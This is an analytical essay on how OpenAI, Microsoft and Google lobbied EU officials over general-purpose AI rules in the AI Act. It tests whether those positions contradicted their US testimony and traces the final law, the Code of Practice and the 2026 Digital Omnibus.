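Industry groups made the same request more bluntly. On 27 September 2022, ten associations led by the software industry group BSA (2022) urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. They argued that these would place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI, harm open-source development in Europe and slow the adoption of AI. In November, an *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) asked for separate definitions of developers and deployers. Around 15 associations repeated the main request a year later and asked that developers be able to prohibit high-risk uses of their systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

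These statements were public, so they are not private lobbying, but Corporate Europe Observatory argues that some of the groups obscured who was behind the campaign. It reports that Microsoft created BSA in 1988 and that Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta sponsored Allied for Startups, which signed the September statement. Allied for Startups replied that it forms its positions with its member associations and that the proposed duties would also apply to many European start-ups. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who led a rival association of small digital companies, told the Observatory that large technology companies had asked some of his network's members to sign. His association advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small companies.

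The US government sent EU officials similar advice in *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an unofficial diplomatic document. It recommended separating the responsibilities of a general-purpose system's original manufacturer from those of the companies that use it to build high-risk AI. The US government argued that suppliers might have "limited visibility" of later uses, so making all of them meet the risk-management rules would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible. It also objected to any duty to share trade secrets with other companies in the supply chain, and wanted an appeals process for companies that thought officials had wrongly classed their systems as high-risk.

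EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) reported that the US paper went to the Commission and selected officials in some EU capitals, and that it resembled feedback the US had sent to EU lawmakers in March. The US Mission to the EU declined to comment. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the paper to September 2022, while EURACTIV dates it to October. The US government urged the Czech Presidency to rethink the articles on general-purpose AI in the second part of its redraft. But a Council of the EU document (2022) shows that the Presidency was due to present that part, with changes to those articles, on 29 September, so some of the advice may have arrived too late.

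Corporate Europe Observatory calls the paper an "unusually overt display of interference" and stresses the government's close ties to technology companies. The paper's arguments clearly overlap with the companies', and the leading developers were American, but this does not show that the companies wrote or requested it. Much of the paper deals with government concerns, such as whether US agencies could keep sharing information with European police and border authorities without revealing their methods.

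### A CV-screening tool built on GPT-3

To see what the firms' request would have changed, suppose a small software company builds a CV-screening tool on GPT-3 and sells it to a recruitment agency. The tool scores each applicant, and the agency interviews only those with the highest scores.

The tool would be high-risk under every proposal, including OpenAI's redraft of the list. The software company would be its provider, and the agency would be its deployer. The firms' request would have changed OpenAI's role.

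| Task | If GPT-3 counted as high-risk | Under the firms' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the training data | OpenAI for GPT-3, the software company for any data it adds | The software company, which cannot see GPT-3's training data |
| Testing before sale | OpenAI tests the model, the software company tests the tool | The software company tests the tool, and OpenAI decides how far to test the model |
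| Technical documentation | Both companies | The software company, using whatever OpenAI gives it |
| Overseeing daily use | The agency | The agency |
| Answering to regulators for a fault in the model | OpenAI, alongside the software company | The software company |

If the tool gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names, the software company can discover this by submitting the same CV under different names. It can then remove names before the tool scores a CV, though the bias might survive in a subtler form, for instance through the names of schools. It can also switch to another model. But it can't find out which part of GPT-3's training caused the problem or retrain GPT-3.

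If GPT-3 counted as high-risk, OpenAI would have had to examine its training data for bias before selling the model, and a regulator could have demanded the model's documentation. Under the firms' proposal, the regulator would have gone to the software company instead, which would have had to explain a model it did not make. France proposed a compromise in which OpenAI would have met some of the duties and helped the software company with the rest.

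OpenAI told officials that it would not support using GPT-3 to determine eligibility for a job, so it might have cut off the software company's access. Under its proposed exemption, OpenAI would have had no high-risk duties as long as it banned such uses, periodically looked for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The software company would have had all the provider's duties and could have lost access to the model at any time.

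### Who is able to comply?

The firms' best argument is that only the company that chooses a use can judge its risks. If OpenAI doesn't know that someone is using GPT-3 to rank nurses in Portugal, it can't test how fair the ranking is, or say how accurate it should be or when a person should step in. A law that required OpenAI to prepare for every possible high-risk use would make it do a lot of work, probably superficial, on uses that might never occur.

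However, the argument depends on how a company supplies its model. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't see what people do with it. But OpenAI sold GPT-3 through an API, and it had told EU officials that this allowed it to vet customers and monitor their applications. It may not have seen every detail of a customer's CV-screening tool, but it could have asked the customer for those details.

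The main reply is that only the developer can inspect or repair the model. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, cites a warning from ALLAI, an organisation focused on responsible AI, that excluding general-purpose systems would leave the whole burden of compliance to their users. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), an earlier version of the same paper, also includes ALLAI's warning that compliance might be too much for small businesses and start-ups, or even impossible. Each side therefore claimed that the other's plan would require the impossible, and both had a point, because no company in the chain knows both the model and its use.

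Researchers also argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks of its own, beyond those that come from how customers use it, and should not be exempt. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* presents their brief, written by a group including Timnit Gebru, formerly a leader of Google's ethical AI team, with over 50 other signatories. If a model has absorbed a bias from its training data, every product built on it may inherit that bias, and it makes little sense for hundreds of small companies to look for it separately.

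Mozilla (2022), which makes the Firefox browser, argued in a brief on general-purpose AI that companies along the supply chain should share responsibility, to prevent harm without overburdening any one of them. Some political groups in the Parliament also proposed dividing responsibility. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the liberal Renew group would have required original developers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the centre-right European People's Party would have added risk management, data governance and transparency.

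Microsoft had said that suppliers should test their systems, and OpenAI offered to assess misuse. The firms disagreed with their critics mainly about whether the law should require this work. DigitalEurope, a technology industry association, wanted the law to let companies divide responsibilities by contract. That could work between two large companies, but a start-up that builds a CV-screening tool has little power to make OpenAI share its training data. An applicant rejected by the tool is not a party to the contract.

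## Did the EU requests contradict the testimony?

The released documents do not show any firm asking Congress for a rule and asking EU officials to reject the same rule, though Microsoft came close. OpenAI's statements fit together better than its critics suggest, but not comfortably. Whether two statements conflict is a separate question from why a firm made them, and there are three possible answers:

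- **Contradiction:** the firm asks for a rule in one place and opposes the same rule, for the same models, in another. Asking Congress to require outside audits of GPT-4 and asking the EU not to would be an example.
- **Tension:** both statements could be sincere and true, but they sit badly together. A firm might welcome oversight in general and then oppose central parts of the main oversight law on offer.
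- **Difference:** the firm wants two rules for two kinds of model, such as a licence for a model that could help someone design a pathogen and light rules for one that writes job adverts.

Critics have often accused the companies of coming close to contradicting themselves. Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that they publicly called for regulation but privately "fiercely resisted any form of regulation" of foundation models.

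### The dates

OpenAI sent its white paper to EU officials two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified, so the paper can't show that OpenAI was telling senators one thing and EU officials another at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the paper and the testimony, and a developer may reasonably want stricter rules once it has built a more powerful model.

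OpenAI made roughly this defence when Time published the paper. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had commented at the request of EU policymakers, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities. The invitation explains why OpenAI wrote the paper, but not why it asked for those particular changes. The spokesperson didn't withdraw any of the requests.

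The evidence from March 2023 is closer in time to the testimony but shows little conflict with it. When Altman answered Senator Chris Coons in May, he repeated the argument for "learning by operating" that OpenAI had made to the Commission. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, he argued for releasing systems while they were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect", so that people could find their limits and work out what regulation they needed.

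OpenAI also had four recorded meetings with members of the European Parliament that March, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The Parliament's lead negotiators were then proposing to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Little is public about what OpenAI said in such meetings, because freedom-of-information requests don't cover members' notes. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, recalled that OpenAI assured her it was doing all it could to make AI safe but also called for "flexibility", a term too vague to show what it wanted.

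### The threat to leave Europe

On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said at University College London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU. He had met EU regulators on the same European tour. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, reported that Altman had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" if it couldn't, and that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He also called the law "not inherently flawed" and said he would prefer something between the traditional European and American approaches. According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, he told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating" but that he had heard it would be pulled back.

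Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, tweeted that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). The Decoder (2023) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, accused Altman of trying to push his agenda in individual countries and said that the Act's general direction would not change. It added that Altman had reportedly cancelled a visit to Brussels.

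Altman backed down on 26 May. In a tweet quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, he praised a "very productive week of conversations" and wrote that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed, and its customer guidance, *EU AI Act*, now refers to the training data summaries the company publishes to comply with the law.

Taken literally, Altman had said very little, since any company that can't comply with a law has to stop operating or break it. But negotiators were still rewriting the text, so a warning from the maker of ChatGPT put pressure on them whether or not he meant it to. It was also awkward because, a week earlier, he had agreed that a regulator should be able to put an AI company out of business. Altman could fairly reply that he wanted a regulator to shut down unsafe companies, not to impose requirements that nobody could meet, but in the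 remarks Perrigo quotes, he doesn't name a requirement that was technically impossible.

Reporters disagreed about which rules Altman had in mind. Perrigo linked the remark to the high-risk category and quoted Altman on it. SiliconANGLE (2023) linked it to new rules for foundation models, which EU lawmakers had added the month before. Perrigo's account is better supported. If it is right, Altman was repeating the white paper's main complaint eight days after testifying, so OpenAI can't defend the paper's most important request by saying that it belonged to an earlier stage of the debate.

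If SiliconANGLE was right, the remark is harder to reconcile with what an OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo in June, which was that the company had supported the late introduction of foundation models as a separate category. That support counts in OpenAI's favour, because the Parliament's version put some duties on the developer regardless of how customers used the model, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. But OpenAI could support the category without supporting every duty in it, and those duties were lighter than the high-risk ones they replaced.

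Altman made his threat in public, so it wasn't private lobbying. From 24 May, anyone following the news could see that OpenAI objected to the EU's draft, but not what wording the company had proposed.

### Two kinds of model

OpenAI's better defence is that its white paper was about existing models such as GPT-3, while Altman's licensing proposal was about more capable ones. Someone can consistently believe that GPT-3 needs few special rules and that a model able to help create a new pathogen needs a licence.

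The exemption OpenAI drafted for the EU had no upper limit on how powerful a model could be, so the far more powerful models that worried Altman could also have qualified. The request still didn't contradict his testimony, because the exemption applied only to the Act's high-risk duties and the EU could have licensed powerful models under a separate rule, though OpenAI's paper didn't propose one.

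Some of the duties that OpenAI resisted in Europe also resemble ones that Altman praised in Washington.

| Subject | OpenAI to EU officials, September 2022 | Altman to the Senate, May 2023 | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI output | Use the Act's transparency rules, not high-risk status | People should know when content is AI-generated | Agreement |
| Tests before release | No high-risk testing duties for GPT-3 by default | Required tests for models above a threshold | Difference |
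| Outside checks | The developer judges its own precautions | Independent audits for models above a threshold | Difference |
| Information on accuracy and weaknesses | No high-risk disclosure duties for GPT-3 by default | Independent scorecards for AI models are "a great idea" | Tension |
| Dangerous capabilities | Being usable for high-risk purposes does not make GPT-3 high-risk | The law should limit what a model can do, as well as what it does | Tension |

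The tests overlap less than the table might suggest. Altman wanted to test whether a model could copy itself and escape, while the EU's high-risk duties covered accuracy, suitable data and harm to people's rights. A model could pass Altman's test and still mark down job applicants with foreign-sounding names. He also asked Congress for more outside checks than the EU was planning, since the Commission's draft let most sellers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

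The scorecards are a bigger problem for OpenAI, because they concerned models already on sale. Altman told Blumenthal he was excited for a world in which companies publish how their models behave and where they are inaccurate, and independent bodies do the same. The EU's high-risk duties would have required much of this. He may have been thinking of a voluntary scheme, since it is unclear from their exchange whether the law would require scorecards.

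The last row of the table comes from an exchange in which Ossoff asked Altman whether a law should forbid certain capabilities themselves or only their use. Altman answered "both". That seems to conflict with the claim in OpenAI's white paper that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, OpenAI argued that the law should regulate applications and not the technology. That would contradict Altman's answer, but the white paper doesn't go that far. It offers conditions that a developer must meet and doesn't claim that only uses matter. OpenAI could say that GPT-3's capabilities were not dangerous enough.

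### The critics' objections

Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, read the white paper for Time and summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety work, but refused when anyone proposed making that work a "regulatory floor", or legal minimum.

Leufer's word "refused" is a little too strong, because OpenAI did propose to write misuse assessments and precautions into the Act, and a developer that neglected them would have lost its exemption. But Leufer is right about the substance. The paper describes specific practices, such as reviewing sign-ups, monitoring customers' applications and banning images of particular people, but the proposed legal text reduces them to "reasonable mitigation measures". A company could have dropped any one of those practices and argued that it still complied.

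Altman's testimony is only a partial answer to Leufer. He told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, with outside experts probing it for flaws, and he proposed making similar testing a legal minimum for future models. But OpenAI had not offered the EU anything as firm for the models it was selling.

Sarah Chander, of the campaign network European Digital Rights, told Perrigo that OpenAI had used talk of AI's "utility and public benefit" to mask its financial interest in weaker rules. The white paper partly supports her claim, since it mentions the company's non-profit board and the benefits of AI for schools and employers, but not what high-risk status would cost OpenAI. However, her objection concerns the company's candour and motives, and OpenAI's interest in the outcome does not make its argument wrong or its two positions inconsistent.

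### Microsoft and Google

In autumn 2021, Microsoft publicly supported the AI Act's "vision and direction", and a year later it saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. That tension is ordinary, but Microsoft's statements in 2023 conflict more sharply. In March, according to Commission minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, it called for regulation focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Van Sparrentak said that members of the company's ethics team, whom she met that month, pushed for voluntary commitments. In May, Microsoft proposed licences for the most capable models, which would regulate the technology itself.

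This looks more like a change of position than a double message, because Microsoft later took the new position to Europe too. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, it told EU governments that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models "on the market and anticipated". The Observatory treats the paper as a tactical response to inside knowledge of the negotiations, because the press did not report the planned tiers for foundation models until 17 October. Microsoft may well have had inside knowledge, but Smith had already recommended a similar focus to the Senate in September.

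Microsoft's request about outside experts comes closest to contradicting the testimony. During the final negotiations, the company asked EU governments to "remov[e] references to independent experts" from the Parliament's rules for foundation models. In the same months, Smith told senators that a licence might require both internal and external experts to test a model before release. Microsoft also wanted the EU to exempt models that were not yet on the market, although Smith's plan had developers notify the government before large training runs, long before a model reaches the market.

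Microsoft could argue that its request to drop outside experts didn't contradict Smith's testimony, because the Parliament's rules covered all foundation models, while Smith was discussing only frontier models and said "might". If Microsoft had asked the EU to drop outside experts for frontier models specifically, only the word "might" would keep the two positions from contradicting each other. The passages that the Observatory quotes don't show whether it did. Microsoft was consistent on labelling. It wanted the EU's rule limited to images, audio and video, the same content that Smith's plan covered.

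Google's private requests contradicted its public position less, because it had asked for less in public. In the United States, it wanted existing agencies to oversee high-risk uses. In September 2023, it told EU governments that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Google was also open about preferring voluntary measures. In May, Pichai and Breton had announced a voluntary "AI Pact" to cover the period before the Act took effect. Even Google's private opposition to compulsory outside testing matched its public warnings to the NTIA that audits were difficult.

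### A judgement on each firm

OpenAI's positions were in tension but did not contradict each other. Altman's remarks in London might have surprised a senator who had heard him ask for licences a week earlier, but they did not prove his testimony false. The senator could fairly have complained that OpenAI was most supportive of binding rules when they applied to models it had not yet built.

The apparent contradiction is greatest for Microsoft, which promoted outside testing in Washington while trying to remove a reference to outside experts from a European law. But it also asked both Congress and EU governments for binding rules on the most capable models, so Vranken's charge that the companies resisted "any form of regulation" is wrong about Microsoft.

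Google was the most consistent of the three. The only real tension is that Pichai said AI is too important not to regulate, while Google's proposals would have placed few binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Google deserves limited credit for its consistency, since it had promised little in public that its lobbying could contradict.

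## Did the lobbying change the EU rules?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google got most of what they wanted on their main request. The AI Act that became law in 2024 does not treat a general-purpose model as high-risk just because a customer might use it in a high-risk way. But it also puts binding duties on everyone who sells such a model, including some that Google and Microsoft had opposed. The firms' lobbying probably contributed to this result, but it's hard to say how much, because European governments and start-ups wanted similar changes, and lawmakers had technical reasons to treat models differently.

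### From the first draft to the 2023 deal

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. France's 2022 proposal would have applied some of the high-risk duties to it, and the Council kept that idea when it adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to the information service European Sources Online. The Council left the Commission to work out the details later. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that this postponement followed an intense push by large technology companies. Even so, the Council had kept the principle OpenAI most objected to, three months after the company sent its white paper.

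The Parliament went further at first. In March 2023, Benifei and Tudorache, the members steering the bill, proposed a high-risk category for AI that produces complex texts without human oversight, which would have covered ChatGPT. Axel Voss, of the centre-right European People's Party, objected that many of the activities covered "are not risky at all".

By June, the Parliament had replaced this idea with separate duties for foundation models. Their developers would have to account to regulators for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Chander, of European Digital Rights, complained that this covered much less than the Parliament's earlier drafts. Even so, researchers at Stanford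 University found that most developers did not meet the proposed requirements at the time, and many models scored especially badly on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use.

Perrigo reported that this text contained several changes OpenAI had requested, and Chander told him that the company "got what they asked for". Perrigo called the text "final", but it was only the Parliament's opening position. The Council's version still applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, so OpenAI could have lost those changes in the final negotiations. Whether its requests succeeded depends on the 2024 text.

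The top tier that negotiators were considering by October, for "very capable" models, would have required regular checks by independent auditors and a strategy for reducing risks. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten companies would be in this tier, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, and it became uncertain whether the EU could pass the Act before the 2024 European elections. Negotiators agreed on a text on 9 December. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. The final text kept a code of practice, but as a way for developers to comply with binding duties, so the three governments did not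 get self-regulation.

### The duties on general-purpose models

The final Act deals with the drafting problem by separating models from systems. The text published by the Council of the EU treats a model such as GPT-3 as a component, which becomes part of an AI system when someone adds, for example, a user interface. The high-risk duties apply to systems according to their use. A separate chapter applies to general-purpose models once they are on the market, whatever customers do with them.

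Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model for regulators;
- give information about the model to companies that build products on it;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright holders' refusals to let others mine their work;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

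Providers of open-source models are generally exempt from the first two duties but not the last two, according to the text of Article 53 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission (2025) describes the copyright duties the same way in its guidelines for developers.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely, for instance by harming public health or security across the EU. The current law, set out on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of that, so only the ordinary duties would have applied to it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities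 or impact are equivalent, and it must update the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary.

*Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

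The EU therefore uses both measures that Altman had suggested to the Senate, computing power and capability. But it requires no licence, so a company can release a model above the threshold without first asking permission.

### OpenAI's requests and the final text

The table compares OpenAI's 2022 requests with the law as it passed in 2024. "Granted" means that the law matches the request, whatever the reason.

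| OpenAI's request | The 2024 law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat GPT-3 as high-risk by default | High-risk status depends on a system's use, and a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk use becomes its provider | Granted |
| Exempt developers that ban high-risk uses, assess misuse and take reasonable precautions | A ban can free the original developer from having to help the new provider, but not from the duties on general-purpose models | Partly granted |
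| Drop the amendment on human-like text and misleading audio and video, and rely on transparency rules | AI-generated content does not make a system high-risk by itself, but providers must mark it | Granted |
| Allow safety updates without a new conformity assessment | No exception for safety updates as such, only for changes that the provider planned in the first assessment | Refused |
| Limit the education and employment categories to uses with a material effect on people | Systems in these categories can escape high-risk status if they pose no significant risk | Granted, with conditions |
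| Let the Commission add and remove high-risk uses quickly | The Commission can do both without a new law | Granted |

Under the rules in the first two rows, the software company would be responsible for the CV-screening tool built on GPT-3 as its provider, as the firms wanted, and OpenAI would not have to certify the tool. But the software company would need a written agreement with its suppliers to get the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The suppliers would not have to reveal trade secrets. OpenAI would also have its own duties for the model. This arrangement is fairly close to France's original compromise, although the model duties now apply even to developers that ban every high-risk use.

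The exemption for developers that ban high-risk uses is in one respect more generous than the one OpenAI drafted, because it requires no assessments or precautions. A developer only has to state clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. However, the exemption only removes the developer's duty to help a company that does so anyway.

OpenAI lost little when lawmakers refused its request on safety updates. GPT-3 isn't high-risk in itself, so the company can change the model as often as it likes without a conformity assessment. The refusal affects OpenAI only if it builds a high-risk product or if its updates affect a customer's high-risk product. OpenAI anticipated this in a 2022 footnote.

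The employment and education request did better. Leufer, of Access Now, told Perrigo that an exemption in the Parliament's version "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The final exemption, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, covers systems on the high-risk list that do not materially influence decisions. It applies to a system that:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves something that a person has already done;
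- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews it;
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool that improves the wording of a job advert or drafts exam questions for a teacher to edit would probably qualify. The CV-screening tool would not, because it scores individual applicants. The law calls this kind of automated assessment "profiling", and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The seller of a tool that ranks applicants therefore can't avoid the high-risk category by arguing that the tool only advises the recruiter, as OpenAI's wording might have allowed.

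The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, which Corporate Europe Observatory calls a major win for large technology companies. During the negotiations, the Parliament's lawyers warned that such a rule left companies "wide room" to decide whether their own systems were high-risk, and more than 100 civil society organisations objected. Negotiators still agreed on it in principle in late October 2023. They added some control by requiring a provider that claims the exemption to write down its reasons, show them to regulators on request and register the system in the EU database. Microsoft had wanted companies to keep such assessments internally and share them only on request.

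Google and Microsoft had less success with their requests on general-purpose models. Both wanted to drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome" and Google called unnecessary and hard to implement, but the law requires a public summary of training content. Google also opposed thresholds based on computing power and wanted duties only for high-risk uses, and lost on both points. Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models, but the Act sets some duties for every general-purpose model. Microsoft also wanted transparency rules limited to images, audio and video. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which later amended the Act, makes clear that the duty to mark AI-generated content also covers text.

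Microsoft did better on two other points. The final definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before release, which covers most of what Microsoft meant by exempting models not yet on the market. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to conduct adversarial tests, but it does not require them to bring in outsiders, and it omits the independent auditors included in the October 2023 plan.

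### Meetings and money

Corporate Europe Observatory bases much of its case for the firms' influence on their access to officials. By 12 October 2023, members of the European Parliament had recorded 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Vranken's Social Europe article gives this share as 66 per cent, up from 56 per cent in 2019–22. About one meeting in ten was with civil society. The imbalance was greater in the Commission, whose senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023: 84 with industry (86 per cent), twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings.

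The Observatory also found that the technology sector's spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, mostly because the largest companies spent more. These totals cover lobbying on all issues, so they don't show what any company spent on the AI Act.

The meeting counts are rough too. The Observatory counted a meeting in the Parliament if its title or related subject mentioned AI, so the total includes AI meetings unrelated to the Act and leaves out meetings about the Act that members described in other words. Most members also didn't yet have to publish their meetings.

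Even a perfect count of meetings would show only access. March 2023 was the busiest month in the Parliament, with 67 meetings, and over the next few months the Parliament dropped a proposal to classify ChatGPT as high-risk. According to the Observatory, the lobbying appears to have worked. It may have, but the proposal also caused much of the lobbying, and members like Voss had their own reasons to oppose it. Measuring the firms' influence would require knowing what the Parliament would have done without the meetings.

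The "industry" category also combines companies that want different things. An association of small businesses that wants more duties for OpenAI is counted as industry, just as Google is. Officials may also meet companies mainly to learn how their products work. OpenAI often used its meetings to demonstrate ChatGPT, and in 2023 few people outside the company could have explained it as well as OpenAI could.

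Better evidence would be an official's note that a clause changed at a company's request, or distinctive wording that appeared first in a company's paper and then in the law. In OpenAI's case, the closest match is the word "material". OpenAI asked in its white paper for the high-risk list to focus on uses with a "material impact" on people's opportunities, and the law exempts systems that do not "materially" influence decisions. The match is suggestive, but lawyers use the word all the time. The law does not include the most distinctive clause that OpenAI drafted, a three-part exemption for general-purpose systems.

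OpenAI has not claimed credit for any of the changes, and its 2023 reply to Perrigo leaves open whether the paper contributed to them.

Unequal access could still have mattered a great deal. Meta sent governments a 134-page document covering dozens of articles, with the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions side by side and a fourth column for its own wording and reasons. Few campaign groups have the staff to produce anything similar, and a negotiator with little time may find ready-made wording very helpful. Google and Microsoft also suggested exact wording for changes during the trilogue.

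### Other explanations

The most important alternative explanation to lobbying is that general-purpose AI did not fit an Act designed for systems with a known purpose. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU lawmakers in 2023. The Parliament had to find a place for chatbots in a bill that was already two years old. A separate chapter for models was a sensible solution, and lawmakers could have reached it without OpenAI's lobbying.

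This explains quite well the move away from high-risk status and why lawmakers added duties the firms didn't want, such as the summary of training content. It explains less well why the new duties were relatively light.

European industrial policy explains more of what happened in autumn 2023. Mistral, a French start-up founded that May, raised €105 million within four weeks. It opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put Cédric O, a former French digital minister with close ties to President Emmanuel Macron, in charge of EU relations. O wrote that the Parliament's rules would in practice ban European large language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs and liability. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha raised $500 million to build competing models, and Robert Habeck, the economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly"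 rules that would cover general-purpose AI.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, a statement from the day of the December talks, blames the three governments' change of position on intense lobbying by the largest technology companies. Its evidence is weak. It cites visits by the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the share of Commission meetings that went to industry, but the Commission didn't change its position. The Observatory's longer report gives a more convincing explanation, that France wanted its own AI industry.

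The same report notes that Mistral's founders had worked for Google and Meta, and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, had invested in the company. These ties may have made cooperation easier. But Mistral had an obvious interest in lighter rules whether or not any American company encouraged it, and a start-up of eighteen people would have found compliance harder than Google would.

Mistral's influence can't explain the earlier changes, however, because the company did not exist when OpenAI sent its white paper and was only weeks old when the Parliament voted in June 2023. The firms' lobbying is more likely to have influenced the Parliament's decision than the French government's.

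Many companies besides AI developers wanted the exemption for systems that fall into a high-risk category but pose little risk. Uber told the Commission that it was "problematic" to class all AI used in employment as high-risk without looking at individual cases. Spotify was worried about the high-risk categories in general, and Snap objected to including systems that sort people by biometric traits. OpenAI's request was one of many, so the exemption may well have passed without it.

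Lobbying by the large AI developers more likely explains the removal of independent auditors, since Microsoft and Google had both argued against requiring outside experts. There were practical objections to the requirement, but OpenAI had already used such experts to test GPT-4, so the idea was workable. However, governments also pushed for weaker rules. In August 2023, the US government suggested to EU officials that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent, and three months later France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules. The records don't show which of these pressures mattered most.

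### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties on general-purpose models are short and omit many details. For example, they require developers to assess systemic risks without specifying how. To fill in such details, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Google had asked for such a code during the trilogue, but wanted it to define which models would be covered, which the Act had already done.

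Companies could influence the Code fairly openly, because the Commission invited model developers to take part. OpenAI says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it "contributed to and endorsed" the Code and a second one on labelling AI-generated content. Taking part gave developers a chance to weaken the standards they would have to meet, but a code written without them might have included tests that nobody knew how to run.

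Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed the general-purpose Code. Meta refused, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures are poor evidence of whether lobbying had weakened the Code. A company might sign because it already did nearly everything the Code required, or because it had to meet the legal duties anyway and wanted to know what regulators would accept.

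OpenAI's statement also calls for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules, a phrase vague enough to fit almost any position, but its account of labelling is more informative. By July 2026, OpenAI was using both kinds of tool it had suggested to EU officials in 2022, at least for images. Content Credentials attach details about a file's origin, and SynthID adds a watermark that can survive if those details are lost. OpenAI was extending labelling to audio and said it was also working on text. On labelling, the company supported in practice the kind of rule it had proposed privately, although it took years to do so.

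### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The start date for the listed uses, such as recruitment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already need safety checks moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The EU justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission said that consultations with stakeholders in 2025 had revealed implementation problems. Such consultations give companies a chance to ask for a delay, but the problem was real, because it is hard to prove that a system meets the law's requirements before the standards that explain them are finished.

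The Omnibus also made several duties lighter. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, only to support their learning. Companies that exempt their own systems from high-risk status still have to register them, but with less information. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. But if the system is meant for public authorities, its provider has until August 2030 to comply.

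The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, whereas one would expect it to relax them if frontier AI companies had been the main force behind it. It also added obligations for some suppliers. If someone else turns a company's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the company must now provide technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The duty to reach a written agreement with makers of high-risk products now expressly covers suppliers of AI models, and regulators can fine companies that neglect either obligation. However, the exemption for developers that ban high-risk uses remains, and these provisions are among those that do not apply until December 2027.

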